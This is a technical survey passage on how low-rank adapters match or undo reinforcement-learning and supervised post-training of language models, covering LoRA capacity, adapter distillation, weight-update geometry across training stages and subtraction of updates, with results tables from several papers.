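### Low-rank runs that match full training

Thinking Machines tested the prediction on Llama-3.1-8B rather than Qwen because Qwen's pretraining data had already improved its mathematics. When each method used its best learning rate, rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full training on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. On DeepMath, a larger and harder collection, Qwen3-8B-Base had almost the same learning curve at every rank tested, and models trained with LoRA learned to backtrack and check their work as they did with full training. Placement mattered more than rank, with adapters on the attention matrices alone doing worse than adapters on the MLP layers, the feed-forward blocks that contain most of the weights.

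Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used a much smaller adapter. It can change each matrix only within its two strongest singular directions, mixes those directions through fixed random matrices, and shares a few trained numbers across the whole network. Training 13 of these numbers (26 bytes) with GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76 to 91 per cent. SFT with 13 numbers reached 83 per cent.

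Part of that gain may come from the answer format, because the same untrained model gets 88.2 per cent on GSM8K in a separate set of results that uses baseline scores from an earlier study. The harder tests are more informative: after training on MATH, 13 parameters gave two thirds of the full-training gain averaged over six benchmarks, and 196 parameters gave 87 per cent. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge is already in the model and training mainly changes its style, for instance by making its answers longer.

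There is less evidence outside mathematics. In RLHF, Sun and colleagues trained 0.2 per cent of LLaMA 7B's parameters, and their model outperformed a fully fine-tuned one. However, the fully fine-tuned model was publicly released by another group, so other differences in training may explain the result. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained Qwen 3 8B on logic puzzles and found that a rank-8 LoRA scored 11.8 per cent, compared with 19.1 per cent for full training. They ran only one seed, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the general rule that LoRA matches full training.

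### Copying a finished model into an adapter

All these adapters learned from scratch. For reversal it matters more whether a small adapter can reproduce what full-weight training has already done. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, tested this on four pairs of models, each a base model and its RL-trained version, from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. They attached a rank-32 adapter to the base model's attention matrices and trained it to minimise

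KL(RL-trained model ‖ base model + adapter)

token by token, on answers the RL-trained model had written to 100 randomly chosen problems. The adapters had 0.27 to 0.49 per cent as many parameters as the base models. All four matched their teacher's accuracy on MATH-500 and GSM8K.

The teacher's probabilities give detailed feedback at every token, so sparse reward can't explain why a small adapter is enough here. The difference between the two models must itself be fairly simple, at least on mathematics. Matching scores on two tests can't establish Akgül and colleagues' claim that the adapter captures the "entire distributional change".

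They also compared the base and trained models' preferred next tokens along answers written by the base model. The models disagreed at 1.0 to 4.1 per cent of positions, where the trained model's choice was almost always among the base model's top five and ranked about second on average. Replacing the base model's token at just those positions reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly. This match is not strong causal evidence, because it follows almost automatically from the design. Both models always took their top token, so correcting every disagreement produces the trained model's own answer. The experiment does show how few corrections were needed.

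These counts also miss changes in confidence. If the base model gives a token a 60 per cent probability and the trained model gives it 99, the position counts as unchanged, even though the base model would pick a different token 40 per cent of the time. Recovering the base distribution also requires restoring that variety.

A small adapter can produce a similar improvement without reinforcement learning. Akgül and colleagues sampled 1,000 of the base model's answers to 50 problems that it sometimes solved, then trained a rank-32 adapter to favour the choices made in correct answers and avoid those made in wrong ones. They did this only where the base model was uncertain, and trained the adapter to preserve the base model's probabilities elsewhere. Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 29.8 to 50.2 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 49.6 per cent for a version trained with GRPO.

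### What a rank-1 adapter encodes

In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train a rank-1 adapter on Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. The training data was 1,000 worked answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning.

| Test | Before | Rank-1 LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
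| AIME 2024 (problems without figures) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH-500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The bit count helps explain why SFT worked at rank 1 here. The training set had about 10 million tokens, which by the rough rule contain at most 10 million bits. The adapter had a little under 0.03 per cent as many parameters as the model, enough to store about 19 million bits.

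A rank-1 adapter projects the input to each adapted matrix onto one direction, which gives a single number, so researchers can look up the text that makes this number large. One direction responded to "Wait", another to single-letter variables and exponents, and another to the position numbers in names of molecules. The adapter's directions responded more often than ordinary MLP neurons to mathematical symbols, problem instructions, answers and the language of reasoning. A language model labelled the directions and rated only 22 per cent as having one clear meaning. After a further decomposition into about 2,000 features, it rated 62 per cent of the features as having one clear meaning.

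These labels describe when a direction is active, which may not reveal its effect on the model. Ward and colleagues tried to steer the model along individual directions, with inconclusive results. Removing whole groups of adapters gave clearer results. Without the attention adapters, the model still beat its starting point. Without the MLP adapters, it did poorly on all three tests and fell below its starting point on one. But Akgül and colleagues had matched their teachers with attention adapters alone. Different parts of a network can evidently produce much the same improvement, so an adapter's location is weak evidence of where the original training made that improvement.

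### Drift and collapse at higher rank

Extra rank also gives training more room to move the model away from its starting point. Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, derived an upper limit on this drift. Leaving out a small error term, it is

KL(updated ‖ reference) ≤ μe^μ, with μ = √(rk) × (‖B₀‖‖ΔA‖ + ‖A₀‖‖ΔB‖)

where r is the rank, k the width of the input, A₀ and B₀ the adapter's starting matrices, and ΔA and ΔB their changes. The double bars mean the largest singular value. If those terms stay fixed, going from rank 4 to rank 128 multiplies μ by 5.7.

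The proof covers a single-layer network that learns yes-or-no labels by plain gradient descent, and Rottman and colleagues present it as intuition for real language models rather than a prediction. It also assumes that B starts at random values, unlike in an ordinary LoRA. Their experiments, with one run per setting, do show the trend in three models with 1 to 3 billion weights. After 300 training steps on GSM8K, adapters of rank 64 and above had drifted roughly ten times as far as those of rank 16 and below, with little difference in accuracy. When they trained the smallest model without the KL penalty, full training collapsed to zero reward, while a rank-16 LoRA was unaffected.

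Kazakov and Javat found a much sharper limit. They trained the base version of Qwen 3 8B with GRPO on 5,399 of the hardest DeepMath problems, changing only the rank:

| Rank | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.3% | 79.3% | 78.1% | 76.2% | 77.3% | 73.1% | 4.7% | 2.3% |

Full training scored 77.3 per cent. The collapse was a failure of optimisation rather than capacity, because a rank-128 adapter can represent every update that a rank-1 adapter can. The rank at which training collapses can also change with batch size. With batches of 128 instead of 64, rank 64 dropped to 8.7 per cent, and a second seed gave nearly the same result. Thinking Machines saw no collapse at rank 128 with the same base model, but they had tuned the learning rate for each rank. Kazakov and Javat used one recipe throughout and acknowledge that tuning could change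 the rank at which training collapses. The effect of a high rank also depends on the model. In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026), rank 256 helped Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct but brought Qwen3-0.6B close to collapse.

A higher rank is therefore not necessarily safer for reversal. A collapse could also be mistaken for successful reversal, because a model that scores 4.7 per cent has lost the mathematical ability it gained, but nothing suggests that it has returned to its base model.

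### Does an easy step forward imply an easy step back?

If the reinforcement-learning fine-tuning was done with a LoRA, subtracting that adapter undoes it exactly. Reversal is harder when the full weights were trained, because subtracting an adapter from a separate LoRA run would leave the difference between two unrelated updates.

The distillation result supports a stronger inference. Let A be the adapter that makes the base model imitate the RL-trained one, and let ΔW be the full-weight update. If both changes are small enough for the outputs f to respond linearly, with sensitivities J, then matching outputs means that J·A ≈ J·ΔW, and therefore

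f(W_RL − A) ≈ f(W_base) + J·ΔW − J·A ≈ f(W_base)

On this reasoning, subtracting the small adapter A from the fine-tuned model should restore the base model's outputs, although the weights would still differ from the base model's by ΔW − A. This assumes that outputs change linearly with the update, which is doubtful because accuracy levels off as an update gets stronger. A also matches the effect of ΔW only on the kind of text it was trained on. On other text, such as a story or a request for medical advice, subtracting A could leave the trained behaviour in place or introduce a new change.

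The one-bit argument is weaker support for reversal, because undoing a change can take more information than making it. An instruction to set every weight to zero takes a few bits, but reversing it takes all the information in the model. Reinforcement learning changes the model much less. If real training stays close to the ideal solution of its objective, which anyone who knows the reward can reverse, undoing the training takes no more information than the training itself. If training also blurs differences among outputs that the model has stopped producing, the adapter has to relearn those differences from data.

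Reversal also has a stricter target, because many different models would earn full reward on a set of mathematics problems, while the reversed model must match the base model's distribution over every kind of text. Training towards that distribution uses text or the base model's probabilities, so the backward step is supervised. The information needed depends on how far apart the models are. Suppose that encoding text generated by the base model takes 0.05 more bits per token with the RL-trained model than with the base model. This excess is the KL divergence, measured in bits. Over 20 million tokens it adds up to 1 million bits, a sixth of the rank-1 capacity in the earlier example. At 1 bit per token it would be 20 million bits, more than three times that capacity, and the adapter could capture the differences only if they followed a pattern it could learn.

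The forward results therefore make it likely that a small adapter can remove most of RLVR's effect on a model's answers in mathematics. They give no reason to expect that the adapter would recover the original weights, and little reason to expect that it would restore the base model's distribution on text far from the training problems. They also apply only to the RLVR stage. Most released assistants went through SFT first, so even a perfect reversal of RLVR would return the SFT model rather than the base model.

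## How supervised fine-tuning, distillation and reinforcement learning change the weights differently

The weights of a released assistant usually include the sum of updates from several training stages. SFT tends to account for nearly all of the total change, while reinforcement learning makes a much smaller change in directions almost unrelated to SFT's. This affects which earlier model someone recovers by removing a stage, and probably how hard each stage is to remove.

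### How far each stage moves the weights

Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, measured the updates between released checkpoints in 12 training pipelines, for models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. They divided the norm of each update by the norm of the weights before the update. On this measure, SFT changed the weights by 0.6 to 29 per cent, while the DPO or reinforcement learning that followed changed them by 0.03 to 0.7 per cent. The table shows some of their results, with scores averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

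| Model and stage | Size of update | Stable rank of update | Most that rank 16 could cancel | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo 7B, SFT | 18.9% | 382 | 4% | 9.6 → 65.6 |
| MiMo 7B, reinforcement learning after SFT | 0.3% | 69 | 23% | 65.6 → 69.1 |
| MiMo 7B, reinforcement learning from base | 0.2% | 28 | 57% | 9.6 → 49.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B, SFT | 24.8% | 200 | 8% | 7.3 → 61.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B, DPO and RLVR after SFT | 0.2% | 26 | 62% | 61.1 → 68.2 |
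| Llama 3 8B, SFT | 1.9% | 64 | 25% | 4.5 → 10.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, PPO after SFT | 0.1% | 20 | 82% | 10.0 → 11.1 |
| Mistral 7B, SFT | 3.8% | 20 | 81% | 3.6 → 5.7 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO after SFT | 0.7% | 27 | 58% | 5.7 → 3.1 |

The fourth column is calculated from the stable rank. If an update has a stable rank of 382, its largest singular component holds 1/382 of the squared norm, so a rank-16 adapter can cancel at most 16/382 of the squared norm, or about 4 per cent. These are upper limits for a matrix with the average stable rank, and the true shares could be much lower.

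MiMo, an open model from Xiaomi, offers the clearest comparison because its developers trained the same base model separately with SFT and with reinforcement learning. SFT raised the score by 56 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by 40 with an update about a hundredth of the size. Mistral is an exception, since its SFT update was more concentrated than the DPO update that followed.

Ranking the stages by how many weights they change gives the same order. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared published checkpoints and counted the weights whose stored bfloat16 values were unchanged.

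| Starting model → trained model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base → Klear-Reasoner SFT | SFT | 0.6% |
| Klear-Reasoner SFT → Klear-Reasoner | GRPO | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base → UniReason SFT | SFT | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base → UniReason RL | GRPO | 68.3% |
| Qwen 1.5B → DeepSeek-R1 distilled 1.5B | SFT on a teacher's answers | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 1.5B → DeepScaleR | GRPO | 53.8% |
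| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 1.5B → ProRL v2 | Reinforce++, long run | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B → UloRL | GRPO | 91.7% |

Across all the comparisons, supervised fine-tuning left 0.6 to 18.8 per cent of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 per cent unchanged. The lowest reinforcement-learning figures came from prolonged training on a mixture of tasks.

Published models differ in their data and settings, which makes the effects of their training methods hard to compare. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, reduced this problem by training Qwen3-8B on mathematics throughout. SFT left 8.1 per cent of the weights unchanged. Starting from that SFT checkpoint, on-policy distillation left 51.6 per cent unchanged and reinforcement learning 77.2 per cent. The effect of distillation therefore depends on the kind used. Training on a teacher's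 text alters nearly every weight, as SFT does, while on-policy distillation alters fewer weights than SFT but more than reinforcement learning.

### The three gates

According to Zhu and colleagues, reinforcement learning changes so few weights because of three constraints, which they call gates: a KL anchor, model geometry and numerical precision.

The KL anchor limits the size of a step. Reinforcement learning reweights answers that the model already produces, so one step can't shift its output probabilities very far. If the shift has a KL divergence of at most K, then to a good approximation

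‖Δ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ)

where Δ is the step's change to the weights and μ is the smallest curvature among the directions it can take, meaning how sharply the outputs respond to a change of weights. DAPO has no KL penalty, but it clips the ratio between new and old probabilities, which has a similar effect. The bound covers only one step. Thousands of steps in the same direction could still add up to a large update, so the anchor doesn't fully explain why the total stays small.

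Pretraining leaves a network with some directions in which a small change of weights greatly alters the output, and others in which it has little effect. Zhu and colleagues propose that, because of this model geometry, a training step with a limited KL budget mostly follows the insensitive directions. Measuring curvature in a large reasoning model takes too much computation, so they use each weight matrix's strongest singular directions as a stand-in for the sensitive ones. In a representative layer of Shen and colleagues' models, SFT rotated these singular directions by more than 10 degrees, on-policy distillation by about 1 degree and reinforcement learning by less than 0.5 degrees.

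Size explains at least part of that difference. By a theorem of Wedin's, the angle θ through which the k strongest directions turn as a group obeys

sin θ ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂ / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁)

where ‖ΔW‖₂ is the update's largest singular value and the σs belong to the original matrix. A small enough update can't turn these directions far, whichever method produced it. Comparing SFT and reinforcement-learning updates of equal size would show whether reinforcement learning avoids the strong directions for any other reason.

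Zhu and colleagues also tested the geometry hypothesis by rewriting two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base in different coordinates, without changing what the model computes. Separate training runs normally change many of the same weights, but in the rewritten layers the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance. This links the pattern to the pretrained weights, although the new coordinates partly guarantee the result, because they make the same change of function fall on different entries of the matrix.

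The precision gate hides small changes, so a weight that looks untouched may have changed by less than bfloat16 can record. The format keeps only two or three significant figures, so the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the weight. The gap is about 0.000008 near 0.001 and about 0.00012 near 0.02, so adding 0.00001 would alter a stored weight of 0.001 but not one of 0.02. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They think rounding amplifies the geometric bias but doesn't cause it, since the training software accumulates gradients in a 32-bit format.

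### Where the changes fall

Reinforcement-learning runs that start from the same model tend to change the same weights. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the distilled 1.5-billion-weight Qwen with different data and algorithms. For each pair, they calculated the Jaccard overlap, which is the share of the weights changed in either run that were changed in both. In a middle layer, the overlap averaged 0.55 to 0.60 depending on the matrix, compared with the 0.37 to 0.47 that would be expected if the changes in each run were independent.

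In Shen and colleagues' models, 73 per cent of the weights that reinforcement learning changed were among the smallest 30 per cent in the matrix. The figure was 54 per cent for on-policy distillation and 32 per cent for SFT. Rounding alone would produce some of this bias towards small weights, and some of the overlap between runs.

Zhu and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning avoids "principal weights", the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of the original matrix, and that SFT targets them. Their counts of where weights changed support the claim about reinforcement learning but provide little evidence about SFT. In Shen and colleagues' comparison, SFT changed 93 per cent of all weights, so any group containing 30 per cent of the weights had to include between 24 and 32 per cent of the changes. The larger rotations after SFT are better evidence that it targets principal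 weights, subject to the difference in size.

The evidence is mixed on whether to build an adapter on a weight matrix's strongest directions. PiSSA, a variant of LoRA, starts from them. In Zhu and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs, it did no better than ordinary LoRA and often collapsed at high learning rates. But the 13-parameter adapter of Morris and colleagues worked entirely within each matrix's two strongest directions, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues kept nearly all of some models' gains after projecting the update onto 1 per cent of the directions. Most of an update may lie outside the strongest directions, while the small part inside them is enough for the benchmark gain.

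Averages over a whole run also hide some variation. *GCPO* (2026) tracked individual training steps and found that overlap with the strongest directions occasionally spiked, often shortly before validation accuracy fell. Deliberately increasing the overlap lowered accuracy, and larger increases lowered it more.

### Rescaling, rotation and routing

Qi and colleagues split each update according to what it does to the base matrix W₀ = UΣVᵀ. They first write the update in the base model's singular directions, P = UᵀΔWV, and then separate three parts:

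ΔW_rescaling = U diag(P) Vᵀ
ΔW_rotation = U (P − diag(P)) Vᵀ
ΔW_routing = ΔW − UPVᵀ

Rescaling changes the strength of existing connections, and rotation makes new connections between existing directions, as with the diagonal and off-diagonal entries of Zhang, Yu and colleagues' matrix M. Routing covers everything else. A rectangular matrix has either some input directions that don't affect its output or some output directions that it never produces, and training can bring these into use. A square matrix of full rank has no routing part. The squared norms of the three parts add up to the squared norm of ΔW, so each part has a definite share of the total.

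Rescaling usually accounts for about 1 per cent or less of the weight change. Qi and colleagues removed it from 25 trained models that had gained at least a point on the mathematics tests, and the scores of 24 changed by no more than 4.3 points. The exception was the 1.5-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which dropped 20.3 points, from 49.2 to 28.9. Its output kept reconsidering earlier steps without ever reaching an answer, and the average number of "Wait" tokens per response rose from 46 to 172.

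Those 24 results are weaker evidence than they seem. Where rescaling makes up a tiny share of the squared norm, removing a random component of the same size also does little harm. A loss of under 4.3 points can also be much of the gain from training. Reinforcement learning had raised one model's score from 35.8 to 42.1, and removing rescaling lowered it to 38.6. The most informative case is Klear-Reasoner SFT, where rescaling made up 15 per cent of the squared norm. Removing it lowered the score by 4.3 points, compared with 15.2 for a random component of equal size.

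He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, compress the whole change into one formula:

W_post ≈ (UQ)(αΣ)(VQ)ᵀ

Here α is a single scale factor and Q is a rotation that acts equally on the input and output directions. He and Cao mainly studied instruction tuning and distillation, but they also report the same pattern after PPO and GRPO.

Researchers tested the scale factor by replacing each post-trained matrix's singular values with the base model's, multiplied by a chosen α. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B then scored 85.6 per cent on GSM8K, up from 85.1, but lost about 4 points on MATH-500. With singular values from a different pretrained model, every score fell to zero. To test the rotation, they restored the base model's singular vectors on only one side of each attention matrix, and every score again fell to zero. Rebuilding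 the missing rotation from the other side returned GSM8K to 84.5 per cent.

He and Cao conclude that the shared rotation holds the core of what post-training taught the model, but it may only reflect closely spaced singular values. When singular values are close together, a small update can rotate the input and output singular vectors by large, matching angles. For example, adding 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries of a 2 by 2 diagonal matrix with singular values 1.00 and 0.99 barely changes the matrix, but turns both sets of vectors by 32 degrees. Undoing the rotation on only one side then connects inputs to the wrong outputs, which badly damages the matrix regardless of what the model had learned.

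The scale factor is more useful for reversal. Multiplying a matrix by 1.08 is a full-rank change that no small LoRA can cancel, but dividing each matrix by its scale factor undoes it. The scale factor may also explain the distilled model's 20.3-point loss. When He and Cao replaced the same model's singular values but kept an overall scale, its accuracy rose. Deleting the rescaling part also removes the overall scale, so the model may need that scale but not the changes to individual singular values.

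### Directions between runs and between stages

Separate reinforcement-learning runs change many of the same weights, but in different directions. Qi and colleagues compared the rotation parts of pairs of updates by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular and −1 for opposite. For models trained separately with reinforcement learning from a common start, the similarity was 0.003 to 0.037. This is above chance, but the updates are still nearly perpendicular, so an adapter that cancels one run's update would leave most of another's in place.

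When reinforcement learning follows SFT, the total update is ΔW_SFT + ΔW_RL. Qi and colleagues examined 12 later training stages, some of which used DPO, and found that the median cosine between the SFT update and the later update was always within 0.008 of zero. Random matrices of this size are also nearly perpendicular, so the researchers compared each result with the value expected by chance. Six of the later updates were slightly but significantly opposed to the SFT update, three were slightly aligned with it and three did not differ from chance.

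In Olmo 3 7B, the norm of the SFT update was 24.8 per cent of that of the base weights, and the figure for the later stages was 0.2 per cent. If the two updates are perpendicular, their squared norms add, so removing the later stages perfectly would bring the weights only about 0.003 per cent closer to the base model.

DPO can change the weights differently from SFT even when both start from the same model. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) compared several losses for training on a fixed set of answers. The DPO update was 13 times smaller than the SFT update. Each update's ten strongest output directions span a subspace, and the smallest angle between the DPO and SFT subspaces was typically 55 degrees. For an offline version of GRPO, the smallest angle with SFT was only 18.5 degrees, so the two updates shared at least one strong direction, although the largest angle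 was 76 degrees. When the model doesn't generate its own training answers, a reinforcement-learning loss apparently isn't enough to make the update completely different from SFT's.

Qi and colleagues report no clean separation between SFT and reinforcement learning, whereas Zhu and colleagues describe two distinct regimes. The disagreement arises partly because they measure different things. The split between rotation and routing depends mostly on the shapes of the matrices, so it is unlikely to reveal which training algorithm was used. Update size, however, distinguishes most SFT updates from most reinforcement-learning updates in Qi and colleagues' own figures.

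Their most striking counterexample is a pair of 14-billion-weight Qwen3 models, UniReason SFT and UniReason RL (trained with GRPO), whose updates have a cosine of 0.98 and almost equal sizes. A wrong starting model is a likely explanation. Qi and colleagues subtracted Qwen3-14B, which Qwen had already post-trained, while Zhu and colleagues list the starting model as Qwen3-14B-Base. If Zhu and colleagues are right, both updates contain the same large difference between the two Qwen releases. The sizes are consistent with this. Suppose the RL update, at 8.25 per cent, is almost entirely the shared difference, and SFT added a small perpendicular change that brought its total to 8.4 per cent. The cosine would then be 8.25/8.4, or 0.98. Zhu and colleagues also found 18.8 per cent of weights unchanged in the SFT model and 68.3 per cent in the RL model, which nearly identical updates could not produce.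 The only other reinforcement-learning update of this size in *GRRR* has a similar mismatch in its starting model.

### Closeness in probability

A small change in weights can alter behaviour greatly, so it helps to compare output probabilities as well. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, some with SFT and some with GRPO without a KL penalty. At equal accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept much more of their performance on unrelated benchmarks than the SFT models.

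Their explanation is that many different distributions of answers solve a task, and on-policy training tends to find one near the starting model. Suppose a model gives answer A 50 per cent of the time, B 10 per cent and C 40 per cent, and only A and B are correct. Reweighting its own answers until it is always right would give A 83 per cent and B 17 per cent, which keeps the original five-to-one ratio. SFT on examples that always use B would move it to B alone. The KL divergence from the tuned model to the original is 0.51 after reweighting and 2.30 after SFT. Reversing the reweighting would only require restoring C, but reversing SFT would also require knowing how often the original gave A, which can't be determined from the SFT model.

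The KL divergence between the original and tuned models on the new task predicted forgetting closely in a small image-classification experiment (R² = 0.96) and less closely in the language models (R² = 0.71). The size and sparsity of the weight changes did not predict forgetting consistently. Shenfeld and colleagues also ran SFT on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning, and the resulting model forgot no more than one trained with reinforcement learning directly. This suggests that the distribution a model learns affects forgetting more than the training algorithm does. Some SFT stages may therefore leave a model nearly as close to its starting point as reinforcement learning would.

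### Attempts to restore what SFT lost

In an early draft of *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) tried to repair the damage from SFT by editing singular vectors. They trained Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen-2.5-7B on a game of combining four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the generalisation test. Llama's accuracy on the changed rules peaked at 17.5 per cent early in SFT and fell to 9.0 per cent by the end. PPO then raised it to 15.4 per cent, recovering 75 per cent of the drop.

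Jin and colleagues also edited the SFT model directly, keeping its singular values but restoring earlier singular vectors, either those with the top 20 per cent of singular values or all those in the first quarter of the layers. They report that this recovered 70 to 80 per cent of performance on the changed rules. If that is a percentage of peak performance, it should be compared with the 51 per cent that Llama had before any repair.

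A fifth of the directions is also far too many for a small adapter to replace. In a 4096 by 4096 matrix, that is 819 directions, and replacing their vectors on both sides can require a correction of rank 1,638. A LoRA of that rank has 80 per cent as many parameters as the matrix.

The fuller follow-up, *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025), found that restoring singular values alone changed almost nothing. Restoring the strongest 768 singular vectors, or the weakest 1,024, improved Llama's performance on the changed rules, but Qwen barely responded. Qwen-2.5-7B's average on six benchmarks outside mathematics, including safety and truthfulness, fell from 55.3 to 51.1 during SFT on reasoning examples, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 54.6. In the card game, reinforcement learning recovered lost performance only when it started from a middle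 range of SFT checkpoints.

Preventing the rotation also seems to help. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) penalised changes to the strongest singular directions during SFT. With this penalty, Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion weights forgot less and were better starting points for reinforcement learning.

### Which model comes back, and which stage is harder to undo

Subtracting the exact reinforcement-learning update returns the SFT model by definition, with any midtraining still in place. A good low-rank approximation should give roughly the same model, because the reinforcement-learning update contains almost nothing of the SFT update. In the nearest test, the first of Jin and colleagues' papers replaced the singular vectors of Llama's reinforcement-learning model with those of its SFT model. Accuracy on the changed rules fell from 16.2 to 10.6 per cent, close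 to the SFT model's 9.0. Qwen's accuracy fell only from 19.8 to 19.0. Singular values barely change in training, so this swap nearly restores the SFT matrices and is weak evidence of what a small adapter would do.

Undoing reinforcement learning could make a model behave less like its base model, because it would bring back any damage from supervised fine-tuning that reinforcement learning had repaired.

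SFT, and distillation on a teacher's text, should be harder to undo than reinforcement learning. This is an inference, since none of these papers trained an adapter to reverse either stage. SFT and this kind of distillation make larger and usually less concentrated updates, and Cai and colleagues' rank-1 reconstructions of SFT were poor. Shen and colleagues also found that when they confined later updates to 16 directions per matrix, fixed early in training, on-policy distillation worked as well as before but SFT did much worse.

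Partly removing a large SFT update may also break the model, whereas partly removing a reinforcement-learning update may leave most of the trained behaviour in place. ΔW is the sum of rescaling, rotation and routing, so adding only one of them to the base model is the same as deleting the other two from the trained model. Qi and colleagues did this with Klear-Reasoner SFT, which scored 60.4, up from 21.2 for its base. It scored 9.5 with rotation alone and 9.7 with routing alone, both worse than the base. MiMo, trained by reinforcement learning from its base, kept 68 per cent of its gain with rotation alone and 76 per cent with routing alone.

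The order of difficulty may not hold for every model. One SFT stage in *GRRR* moved the weights by only 0.6 per cent, slightly less than Mistral's DPO stage. A large distance between the weights also does not rule out distribution recovery.

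## Subtracting the update when the base model is available

Reversal is simplest when the developers have released both the base model and the post-trained one. Subtracting one set of weights from the other gives ΔW, and the models on the straight line through the two have weights

W(λ) = W_base + λΔW

Setting λ = 1 gives the post-trained model, and λ = 0 gives the base model. At λ = 0.5, every weight is halfway between its base and post-trained values. Values above 1 exaggerate the changes post-training made to the weights, and values below 0 move the weights past the base model in the opposite direction.

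Reducing λ from 1 to 0 subtracts all of ΔW and recovers the base weights, apart from rounding error, whatever the rank of ΔW. This is not useful by itself, because anyone who can compute ΔW already has the base model. Subtraction is useful when someone has trained the post-trained model further, wants to remove only part of the update, or wants to store the reversal as a small adapter.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow-FT*, ran an experiment that amounts to subtracting the update after further training. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 1,000 medical reasoning examples, then added the resulting weight change to the base model. This is the same as subtracting the instruction-tuning update from the medically trained model:

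W_medical − (W_instruct − W_base) = W_base + (W_medical − W_instruct)

The medically trained model scored 24.0 per cent on the medical questions of MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU. After the subtraction it scored 12.3 per cent, close to the base model's 13.1, so it had lost the advantage from instruction tuning. It is unclear whether the medical training survived, because that training had not improved the score.

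### Subtracting only the strongest directions

The rank-r adapter that comes closest to a full reversal subtracts ΔW_r, the sum of the r largest pieces of the SVD, and leaves the rest of the update in the model:

W_post − ΔW_r = W_base + σᵣ₊₁uᵣ₊₁vᵣ₊₁ᵀ + σᵣ₊₂uᵣ₊₂vᵣ₊₂ᵀ + …

share of squared norm left = (σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

For the earlier example with one singular value of 10 and 400 of 1, the results are:

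| Rank subtracted | Squared norm removed | Distance from base (22.4 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20.0 |
| 16 | 23% | 19.6 |
| 64 | 33% | 18.4 |
| 401 | 100% | 0 |

After the first direction, each further one removes only 0.2 per cent.

An update can be small and still have full rank, as it would if every weight changed by a tiny, independent random amount. Wu and colleagues compared base and instruct models by dividing the summed absolute differences between their weights by the summed absolute weights of both models. The ratio averaged 0.016 for Llama-3.1-8B and was below 0.05 for every pair they tested. Since the denominator counts both models, 0.016 means the average change was about 3 per cent of the average weight. But multiplying any update by 0.01 shrinks all its singular values by the same factor, so its rank stays the same, as does the share that a rank-16 adapter can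 remove.

### The rank that real updates need

In *RE-Adapt*, Fleshman and Van Durme (2024) treated the instruction-tuning update ΔW as a ready-made adapter. They trained a base model on new text and then added ΔW at reduced strength, so that the model gained the new knowledge and could still follow instructions. For a low-rank version, they kept enough rank-one pieces of each matrix's update to retain half of its squared norm. The low-rank updates had 19 per cent as many parameters as the original model for Llama-3 8B, 27 per cent for Mistral 7B and 30 per cent for Gemma 7B. In a 4096 by 4096 matrix, 19 per cent corresponds to a rank of about 390.

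A low-rank update that kept half of the full update's squared norm was enough for answering questions. On questions about news from 2020, Llama-3 scored 46 with either update, while the instruct model trained directly on the same news scored 38. The score measures how much of the reference answer appears in the response.

In *PHLoRA*, Vasani, FitzGerald and colleagues (2025) used much lower ranks. They fine-tuned all the weights of Amazon's Nova models on five tasks, extracted adapters from the updates by truncated SVD, and added these adapters to the base models. The table includes two of their results on TAT-QA, a set of questions about financial reports.

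| Rank | Squared norm kept, all tasks | Nova Micro, accuracy | Nova Pro, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 35–44% | 83.5% | 55.2% |
| 64 | 41–52% | 84.1% | 58.0% |
| 512 | 68–78% | 85.0% | 61.0% |
| Full | 100% | 85.0% | 62.5% |

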